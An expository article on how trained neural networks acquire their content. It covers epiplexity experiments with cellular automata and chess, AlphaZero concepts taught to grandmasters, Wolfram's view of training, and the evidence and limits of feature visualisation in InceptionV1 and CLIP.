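An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, so a table with eight yes-or-no entries defines a rule, and there are 256 rules in all. Finzi and colleagues used three of them:

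- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour.
- Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's colour, but reverses it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black.
- Under rule 54, each cell keeps its own colour, but reverses it if at least one neighbour is black.

They ran each rule for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first.

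| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | As high as possible | None |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 mostly shifts the pattern to the right, which is easy to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the pattern so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing from its output. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. All three rules are eight bits long and ran for the same number of steps. Rules 30 and 54 even have the same formula, with the cell and its left neighbour swapped. The length of a rule and the amount of computation used to run it therefore indicate very little about how much a network can learn from its output.

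A single process can also produce both structure and randomness. The Lorenz equations are a short set of formulas that describe a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's state so far ahead that knowing the starting point no longer helped. The model could not predict where the system would be, but it learned roughly how often the system visits each region, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. That shape is hard to see from the equations without running long simulations.

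### Learning more than the generating program contains

A model that predicts data perfectly has to match the process that generated them, but it may need more structure than the generating program has, because generating data can be much easier than predicting them. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name on the last page has to work it out from those clues.

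One experiment tested this by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and giving the network the starting row without its first h cells. This left 2^h possible starting rows, and the loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest value possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network tries every possible starting row and rules out those that conflict with the output so far. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden, although the only addition to the generating program was an instruction to delete them.

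The other experiment used random sequences drawn from eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. The network was given a sequence of 512 symbols and part of the table of probabilities that had produced it. To predict well, it had to look up the probabilities it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that does both. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network was given all or none of it. The network learned to estimate probabilities even though the program that generated its data contains no procedure for doing so.

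Limited computing time can have a similar effect even when nothing is hidden. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared two kinds of transformer. One predicted the last row directly. The other, which they call looped, first wrote out every fourth row, so it could simulate the automaton in short stages. With little computation, the direct models gave the shorter description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the looped models gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

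The likely explanation is that the direct models had to learn many separate regularities. Rule 54 produces *gliders*, small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide, and a network that has learned how they move can predict roughly where they will end up. A network with enough compute to simulate every step needs only the eight-bit rule. This explanation fits the measurements well, but the researchers inferred it from description lengths and did not identify gliders in the weights. They also expect such a drop to be rare with natural data, where a simple rule that reproduces everything is usually unattainable.

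### The same chess games in two orders

Kolmogorov complexity barely depends on the order of the data. Describing a list of chess moves and then the final position takes about as many bits as describing the position first and then the moves. But for an observer with limited time, the order can matter a great deal. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from their product is hard.

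Finzi and colleagues trained models with 1 to 160 million weights on chess games from Lichess. In one format, the moves came before the final position, so a model could work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to predict a game that led to it. The second format was harder to predict and produced higher epiplexity. With little computation, the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns that both formats share.

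The extra content helped with one of two new tasks. After further training on 50,000 examples, the models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the model that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage and how large it was. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent the board in more detail. They stress that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, not whether that structure helps with a given task.

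This result complicates the view that content comes from the data. Both models trained on the same games, and swapping the two halves of each record takes a few characters of code. The data set limited what the models could learn, but the format of the records affected how much of it they learned.

### What has been proved

Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create information, as they define it, in the form of randomness. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume, a short program can turn a few random bits into a long string with almost the maximum time-bounded entropy. A related proof, which also concerns randomness rather than structure, shows that the order of the data can change its total time-bounded entropy.

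The theorem about structure is much weaker. It assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse. Under this assumption, the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40, so the theorem guarantees nothing close to the megabytes in a trained network. The proof works by counting and does not produce an example.

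The proof also uses a generator with a built-in secret key that is longer than the epiplexity the theorem guarantees. It therefore does not show that a fast, short program can produce more structure than its own length, which is the claim that would explain AlphaZero. Finzi and colleagues offer that claim as a conjecture, and they think it likely that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, even for an observer with more time than the program had. Their experiments with hidden inputs and gliders support the conjecture, but only for small systems. They also have not proved that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton full of moving patterns, meets their formal definition of emergence.

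They also did not estimate AlphaZero's epiplexity, which would depend heavily on the time limit. An observer with enough time to repeat the whole training could use the training program as the description, and the epiplexity of AlphaZero's play would shrink to about ten kilobytes, much like the sudden drop in the rule 54 experiment. The weights can contain megabytes of structure only for an observer, such as a human chess player, who has time to run the finished network but not to repeat the training, which took thousands of hours on specialised chips.

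### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Two studies suggest that at least some of what AlphaZero's weights encode is knowledge in the ordinary sense, useful outside the network. One of them, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. Human players and AlphaZero evidently reached some of the same ideas from the rules of chess.

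In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that human players did not already have. They used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's activations that was consistently stronger along the preferred line, and treated this direction as a candidate concept.

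The next two tests eliminated most of the candidates. In the first, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of each concept, and checked whether it improved on new examples. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. In the second, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept better than activations from top-level human games could. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

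Four grandmasters then took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of the world rankings. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

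| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew the bishop. The pawn move weakened the squares around the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible in one of the main lines. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the analysis. The same player went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

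The numbers are small. The combined scores correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, so general practice may explain part of the gain. But the scoring may have hidden some learning, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before choosing another. The lessons failed to teach at least one concept, which involved giving up material and king safety for space. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards.

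Even so, all four improved after seeing only about a dozen examples. That would be surprising if AlphaZero played well only because it had memorised positions. Some of what it computed from the rules was general enough for people to use.

### Wolfram's account: selecting complexity that already exists

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), also traces the complexity of trained networks to computation, but has a different view of what training does. Even very simple programs can behave in complicated ways, as rule 30 does. Wolfram argues that training searches through the behaviour that simple programs already produce until it finds some that happens to give the right answers, rather than building an orderly mechanism. He compares the result to a wall made of stones that were lying around. The stones fit together, but their pattern can be explained only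 by which stones were available.

A central idea in this account is *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to run every step. Wolfram argues that trained networks rely on such processes and that there is therefore usually no general explanation of how they work.

The evidence comes from systems simple enough to draw, such as a cellular automaton with three colours and a rule table of 27 entries. The goal is a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 40 steps. The method starts with an empty rule, repeatedly changes one entry at random, and discards any change that takes the pattern's lifetime further from 40 steps. This reaches the goal, and repeated runs find rules that seem to work in quite different ways.

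Wolfram's *rule arrays* are closer to neural networks. Every cell at every step has its own choice between two simple rules, and these choices act as the weights. Wolfram used random changes to find arrays whose patterns lasted exactly 50 steps. A single instance of the second rule in the right place solves this problem, but the random search usually found a more complicated solution. Other arrays learned to compute a simple step function in 50,000 random changes. The arrays Wolfram built by hand for a small logical function were easy to follow but larger than the ones the search found, which looked random.

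The bound explains part of this. A table with 27 entries and three colours contains at most 43 bits. The search only has to choose those bits, and running the rule produces nearly all the visible complexity of the pattern.

It is less clear whether large networks work in the same way. Wolfram judged that the systems had no mechanism mostly by looking at pictures of them. His training method also differs from gradient descent. The closest equivalent in these systems is to always make the single change that reduces the error most, and when Wolfram tried this, the arrays for the step function nearly always got stuck. Real networks succeed with gradients, changing all their weights slightly at once, so it would be risky to infer how they work inside from systems in which the comparable method fails.

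The results from larger networks also only partly fit the account. Transformers learned nothing from the output of rule 30, which looks the most irreducible of the three automata, but a great deal from rule 54, where shortcuts exist. AlphaZero's activations contain recognisable chess concepts, and grandmasters seem to have learned some new ones. Wolfram allows for such cases, since every irreducible process contains "pockets of computational reducibility", places where a shorter description works. The disagreement is about how much of a network lies in these pockets. The 97.6 percent of candidate concepts that failed the teaching test could have failed because they lay outside the pockets, which would favour Wolfram, or because the search had picked out meaningless directions.

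### Data, computation and chance

The complexity of a trained network can come from its data, from the computation that training performs, or from chance. How much each contributes varies greatly between systems.

In language models, data dominate. Finzi and colleagues found the same ranking as Qiu and colleagues, with text above images, and chess games came in between. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues used *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. When computing power is not the limit, the epiplexity of a data set with D tokens comes to

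S = β / (1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where D₀ and β are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. With the published values for language, a trillion tokens contain about 11 gigabytes of structure and some 330 gigabytes of detail that looks random. A trillion tokens from images of 32 by 32 pixels contain only about 0.6 gigabytes of structure. These figures rest on prequential coding, so the true values may be several times lower, but the gap between text and images is large. Image networks still get most of their content from data, with some help from facts about pictures in the architecture.

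The complexity of what AlphaZero learns comes mostly from computation, since the rules of the game are its only outside input. The same is true of networks that learn cellular automata or modular arithmetic, because a few lines of code generate all their examples.

An untrained network's content comes mostly from chance. A pseudorandom generator produces its starting weights, so they have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. During training, chance affects which of many workable solutions the network reaches, as in Wolfram's repeated runs, but it supplies little useful content.

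The same knowledge can come from different sources in different systems. A network trained on human games can learn the value of a bishop from data, while AlphaZero had to compute it. The players in those games had learned it from experience and analysis, so one system's data may be the result of computation elsewhere. Many language models now combine the two sources. They first learn from text that people wrote, then go through reinforcement learning, in which they may attempt mathematics problems while a program checks the answers. At that stage the outside data consist mainly of the problems and the checker, and the model's own attempts serve much the same purpose as AlphaZero's games against itself.

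## What feature visualisation shows about learned content

A description length measures how much a network has learned, but not what it has learned. For networks that process images, feature visualisation partly shows what they have learned. It produces a picture that strongly activates one chosen *unit*, either a single neuron or a *channel* (all the copies of one neuron that a convolution applies across the input image). If the picture is full of curves, the unit probably responds to curves. A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit responds to.

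### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation takes a trained network, keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

1. Choose a unit.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the network forward and record the unit's activation.
4. Run backpropagation from the unit all the way back to the pixels. This gives the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
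5. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
6. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more.

This is gradient descent with the sign reversed, so its name is gradient ascent. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and wrote its objective as

x* = arg max a(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

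Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and "arg max" means the image with the highest activation. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit on the norm, the procedure could often raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the same norm after every step.

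For example, a unit might receive only two pixels and compute 3x₁ − 4x₂, with ρ = 1. The image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3. The gradient is (3, −4), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, −0.4). Rescaling gives about (0.96, −0.29), which has an activation of 4.04. Further steps approach (0.6, −0.8), which has the maximum activation of 5. If negative values stand for dark pixels, this image is a light pixel next to a dark one, and the unit is a tiny edge detector.

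The best image is also proportional to the unit's weights, 3 and −4. This holds for every unit in a network's first layer, so researchers can display those units' weights directly. A deeper unit's activation depends on the pixels through several layers of other units, so its own weights are hard to interpret without knowing what those units respond to.

### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. They started from nine noise images for each unit, and most led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many separate peaks. They also gave each finished picture to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

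In larger networks the plain method produces noise. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper, although people cannot recognise anything in it. When the procedure starts from a photograph instead of noise, it can produce an *adversarial example*, such as a barely altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

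Nobody fully understands where these fine-grained patterns come from. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace an important part of them to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If so, an unconstrained picture partly reflects the network's architecture rather than anything it learned.

The remedy is to restrict the search to images that have something in common with photographs. In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and raised the network's score for "banana" while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. This produced recognisable bananas. The same method for "dumbbell" produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone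 holding it.

The same post describes a variant that later became famous as DeepDream. It usually starts with a photograph and amplifies whatever a whole layer already responds to. If a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the first steps make it more bird-like, which activates those units more, and a detailed bird eventually appears. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers add whole objects. The network behind many of these images was trained mostly on images of animals, and it filled the clouds with animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues also used a network trained on photographs of places, which turned noise into fantastic architecture.

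By 2017 there were enough remedies for *Feature Visualization* to sort them into three families:

- Penalties on fine detail discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also weaken real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Learned priors bring in a second model, trained on real images, that keeps the result realistic. They give the most lifelike pictures, but it becomes unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the second model.

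With an explicit penalty R(x), such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels, the objective becomes

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from random transformations, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps. The procedure also adjusts the image as a sum of waves rather than pixel by pixel, which makes fine noise slower to form. No second network was involved, so a dog's face in one of these pictures can't have come from a model of what photographs look like. The core of the method has hardly changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the objective of 2009, without the fixed norm, and the same gradient ascent.

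### What the units of InceptionV1 respond to

The best-studied case is InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. *Feature Visualization* includes a picture for every channel. Researchers at OpenAI then spent years going through the units, starting with the 1,056 in the first five layers. They studied the pictures alongside photographs that strongly activate each unit and the weights that connect the units.

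| Part of InceptionV1 | Examples of what units respond to |
|---|---|
| First layer | Edges at a particular angle, contrasts between colours |
| Second layer | Edges at a particular angle, whichever side is darker |
| Third layer | Single lines, corners, tiny curves |
| Fourth layer | Small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| Fifth layer | Larger curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, parted fur, eyes |
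| Middle layers | Fur texture, dog heads, cars |
| Late layers | Whole objects, such as balls of several kinds |

The progression is not perfectly tidy. Many units in the fifth layer have no simple description, and the researchers chose the families they sorted them into partly for convenience.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several of these units in detail. The curve detectors in the fifth layer respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Feature visualisation reliably produces curves. Photographs that activate the detectors strongly contain curves at the right angle, while those that activate them moderately tend to contain curves that are imperfect or at a slightly wrong angle. Drawn curves activate the detectors as expected, but straight lines and sharp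 corners do not. Gradually rotating a photograph makes one detector's activation fade as the next one's rises. Three further arguments rest on the weights that connect these units to others, in what Olah and colleagues call circuits.

High-low frequency detectors are evidence that people can recognise more in these pictures than what they expect to find. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated these units and were confused by them at first. The units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, which is a useful clue to the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus.

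Dog heads are prominent because classifying ImageNet images requires distinguishing more than a hundred kinds of dog. InceptionV1 has many units for dog-related features, including one that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. That unit's visualisation shows an anatomically impossible animal, but photographs confirm the interpretation.

A single image can still mislead. For one unit in the middle layers, plain optimisation produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Optimising several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another, produced some images without eyes and one with edges that curved upwards, but they all showed fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to fur, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

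### One concept in photographs, drawings and text

CLIP, an OpenAI system from 2021, learned from images paired with text from the internet rather than from a fixed list of categories. OpenAI reports that most units in one version of CLIP were easy to interpret using visualisations and images that strongly activated them. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn.

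OpenAI compares the Spider-Man unit to a neuron that neuroscientists had found in a human patient, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Older image networks had nothing similar. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares the Spider-Man unit with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to human faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces.

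Another CLIP unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers tested its role by adding such strings to a photograph of a dog, and CLIP then classified the dog as a piggy bank. Unlike a visualisation, this test shows how the unit's activation affects the output.

CLIP also has units with associations that nobody would have chosen to program. For example, one unit that responds to the Middle East is also associated with terrorism. CLIP learned these associations from the curated subset of the internet on which OpenAI trained it.

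### Did training put the features there?

The argument from these pictures to learned content has four steps.

1. The pictures contain curves, dog heads and so on because adding them raised the activation of the chosen unit.
2. The training recipe does not specify these features. No line of InceptionV1's code describes a curve or a snout.
3. The starting weights are random, so they would contain such features only by accident.
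4. Training therefore put the features into the weights.

People chose ImageNet's category names and assigned them to the images. These labels are part of the data, not the training recipe, but they make it unsurprising that the output unit for "banana" responds to bananas. The middle layers are more informative because ImageNet's labels don't mark curves, snouts or blurry backgrounds. The network had to learn these features by itself to tell the categories apart.

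The third step most needs testing. A convolutional network with random weights already processes images locally and in the same way at every position, and it might respond to some shapes more than others. The trained network should therefore be compared with an untrained one of the same architecture.

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) compared trained and random weights in VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, using three techniques related to feature visualisation.

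The first task was to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it causes in one layer, again by gradient steps on the pixels. The untrained network did better, giving a clearer image after 100 steps than the trained one gave after 2,000. The trained network could rarely recover even the contours from the last pooling layer. The second task was to generate textures, and the third was to repaint a photograph in the style of a well-known artwork. Random weights did about as well as trained ones in both, although trained weights were slightly better for neatly arranged textures.

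For most of the comparison, He and colleagues tried several sets of random weights in each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. But unselected random weights also reconstructed images more accurately than the trained network did.

This shows that an attractive image from inside a network is not, on its own, evidence of learning. A good reconstruction requires only that a layer preserves the photograph's details. Random weights evidently preserve plenty of detail, while a network trained to classify can discard whatever does not help with that task. The result does not show that untrained networks contain curve or dog-head detectors, because He and colleagues did not visualise single units.

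Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, did look at single units, and their results are harder to dismiss. They gave AlexNet, an image network, random weights and measured its responses to faces, scrambled faces and four other kinds of object. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer, or about 0.6 percent, responded significantly more to faces. At the significance threshold they used, about 43 units would pass by accident, so chance in the measurements does not explain most of the 250. The units also responded more to faces that had not been used to select them, and less to faces with the parts rearranged.

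Baek and colleagues then generated preferred images for these units in two ways, and both produced face-like configurations. One method used an image generator trained on ImageNet, so some of the resemblance could have come from the generator. The other built an image from light and dark blobs according to how strongly each blob activated the unit. This method had no trained part, so the rough layout of a face must have come from the untrained network.

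This undermines the third step for rough selectivity. Some units in a large random network will respond more to one small set of images than to another, and the architecture seems to make certain layouts likely. Measured by description length, such units add nothing to the learned content, because the recipe and the random seed already determine them.

They differ from the dog-head unit in InceptionV1, however. Baek and colleagues counted every position of a channel as a separate unit, because copies of the same filter at different positions responded to different things. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* are for whole channels, averaged over all positions. A channel that responds to dog heads wherever they appear is a stronger finding than one position that responds more to centred faces than to a few other objects.

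The statistics also matter when comparing trained and untrained networks. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examined units that seem to respond to a particular number of objects. By the usual test, 12.8 percent of units in an untrained network qualified, more than the 9.6 percent in a trained one. The untrained units had response curves like those of monkey neurons, but only when the test used too few images.

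A different kind of control follows the same network through training. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tracked the strongest response of individual channels during training and projected it back into an image. The images changed, sometimes suddenly, when a different photograph began to activate the channel most. In InceptionV1 and CLIP, the architecture is probably partly responsible for edges, blobs and simple layouts.

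The network's architecture can't explain the Spider-Man unit. The letters of the word "spider" look nothing like a spider, and neither looks much like a man in a red and blue costume. Only people's habits of naming connect them, and no arrangement of layers makes that connection more likely than any other. The links between dollar signs and piggy banks and between dumbbells and arms are arbitrary in the same way. These associations are in the training data but not in the code, so they are the clearest evidence that training put content into the weights.

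### How well people can predict a unit from its pictures

If a picture shows what a unit has learned, people who have seen it should be able to predict which other images will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with channels from across InceptionV1.

In each trial, participants saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very little. The references were either synthetic, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or natural photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the channel strongly. These photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Ten people took part in the first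 experiment and 23 in the second.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% (chance) |
| Synthetic | 82% |
| Natural photographs | 92% |
| A single synthetic image | 65% |
| A single natural photograph | 73% |

People were also more confident with natural photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. The advantage held in most layers. People with experience of image networks did no better than others. Channels that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so the published pictures do not seem to be a misleading selection in this respect.

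The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's usefulness as how much it increases correct predictions. By that measure, the synthetic images add about 32 percentage points and the photographs about 42. Both figures overstate the method's usefulness, because a real user also has to judge images that activate a unit moderately.

The result is a problem for feature visualisation, since photographs were only meant to be a baseline and are much easier to collect. *Feature Visualization* had argued that optimised images, unlike photographs, separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Suppose a unit responds to dumbbells, and nearly every photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm. Photographs can't show whether the arm matters, whereas optimisation adds an arm only if it raises the activation. But participants in the experiment didn't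 need to make that distinction, because the new photographs came from the same collection as the natural references, and anyone who matched the arms would have been right. Photographs are therefore the better guide to ordinary images. The experiment didn't test whether they are also better for images unlike those in the collection.

Later work compared networks instead of methods. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses. It also tested whether people find units easier to interpret when the units are active in one small area of the image, or when they are active only rarely. Neither property had a meaningful relation to how well people did.

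*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) replaces most of the human judges with computed scores for how clear a unit's example images are, after checking the scores against user studies. The scores differ strongly between common networks, and changing the training recipe can raise them. Adding a loss term that encourages fewer units to be active at once made units easier to interpret overall. How easily people can interpret a network's content therefore depends partly on the recipe, even if the content itself comes from the data.

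### Different routes to the same unit

A synthetic image of a cat and a photograph of a cat can both activate the output unit for cats while producing largely different activations in earlier layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They chose the last layer because nobody disputes what its units represent.

For every layer, they compared the activations caused by two images by calculating how similarly the units ranked from most to least active. They scaled the result so that zero is the similarity between photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane, and one is the similarity between photographs from the same category. A visualisation that works like a real photograph of a cat should score near one in most layers.

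Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations' similarity scores were close to zero, meaning that photographs of cats resembled synthetic cats no more than they resembled photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference is expected, because photographs from one category share backgrounds that a visualisation can leave out, and because visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. But neither reason explains a score near zero in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. If synthetic cats contain recognisable cat parts, the units for those parts should be active. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

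The test covers only output units, which lie at the end of a long chain of layers. Its results are less informative about a curve detector in the fifth layer, where fewer alternative routes are possible and drawn curves, photographs and the weights all support the same interpretation.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a perfect visualisation would let a user predict a unit's activation for other images. They assumed that the user knows exactly which images activate the unit most and least, and how strongly. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation will never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting from these two images can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever the user predicts, some possible unit with the same two extreme images has an activation that differs from the prediction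 by at least half the range. The user can't even be sure of telling whether an activation will be nearer the highest or the lowest value.

An example with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), shows why. One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their extreme images are identical. But when the left pixel (x₁) is white and the right pixel (x₂) is black, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

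In this example, the fixed norm of 2009 would distinguish the two units, because it makes the best image proportional to the weights. But this works only for units that compute a weighted sum of pixels, which deeper units do not. Under the theorem's assumptions, feature visualisation is fully reliable only for units that never change or that depend linearly on a single number. For units known to change very slowly from one image to the next, a user can at least tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

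The theorem is about guarantees, so it concerns the worst possible unit rather than the units that training tends to produce. Borowski's participants correctly judged whether an activation was high or low 82 percent of the time, so real units are evidently more predictable than the worst case, at least near the extremes of their activation. The theorem still rules out trusting a picture simply because the optimisation worked well. Other evidence is needed, such as photographs, drawn test images or the weights.

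Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it processes photographs. They advise using the method to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods.

### Images made for living neurons

In 2019, three groups of neuroscientists applied the same idea to animals. Nobody can run backpropagation through a brain, so they had to find the best image another way.

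Walker and colleagues, working with mice, and Bashivan and colleagues, working with monkeys, used an artificial network to predict how a neuron would respond to an image. They used gradient ascent to find an image with a high predicted response, then showed the animal that image. Ponce and colleagues used trial and error with monkeys. A trained generator turned lists of numbers into images, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the lists whose images made the neuron fire most.

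According to Baek and colleagues, the two monkey studies found that images generated from a network model could control the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. They also found that the preferred images of face-selective neurons in adult monkeys resembled animals or familiar people, depending on each monkey's experience.

This is in one respect a stricter test than any visualisation of an artificial network. Raising a unit's activation is bound to work in the network that supplied the gradient, but an image computed from a model could easily have failed to excite a real neuron. The resemblance to familiar individuals also suggests learned content, since an inherited plan could not specify the faces of a particular laboratory's staff. However, the same caution about the generator applies here, because it had learned from photographs and gave natural-looking images even for Baek's untrained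 network.

### Features that no single unit shows

One unit in the middle layers of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues found a likely origin for such mixtures. Another unit responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so this arrangement lets the network represent more features than it has units.

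Visualising every unit therefore gives an incomplete list of what a network has learned. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a newer method for finding features across combinations of units. It found additional curve detectors that cannot be seen by examining one unit at a time, even though curve detectors were already the most closely studied family in the network. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI searched for a San Francisco unit and found none.

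These cases and the results of Borowski and Geirhos weaken the claim that each picture shows the full role of its unit, but not the claim that training filled the networks with content that nobody wrote. The second claim requires only that some features cannot be explained by the recipe or by chance, and the Spider-Man unit is enough to establish it. If anything, features spread across many units mean that the networks have learned more than the pictures show. The first claim has to be tested separately for each unit. Even with seven separate arguments for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare image without a curve also activates them.

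## Whether learned content has a short description

Researchers spent years studying the units of InceptionV1, and they ended up with many findings about individual units and no overall explanation. Lillicrap and Kording gave a reason in 2019 to expect this. Their argument has three premises:

1. The training recipe is short, and people understand it.
2. People can only understand things that have a short description.
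3. A system that performs well in a complicated world has no short description.

If all three hold, people can understand how a network came about but not what it learned, and studying the recipe is the best way to understand the network.

The recipe gives people practical control as well as a description they can read. Anyone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the loss can change them to train a network for a different problem. Lillicrap and Kording thought that the weights alone were of little use beyond their original task. That claim now looks weak because developers routinely adapt trained models to new tasks, although they usually do so with more training, which still requires a recipe.

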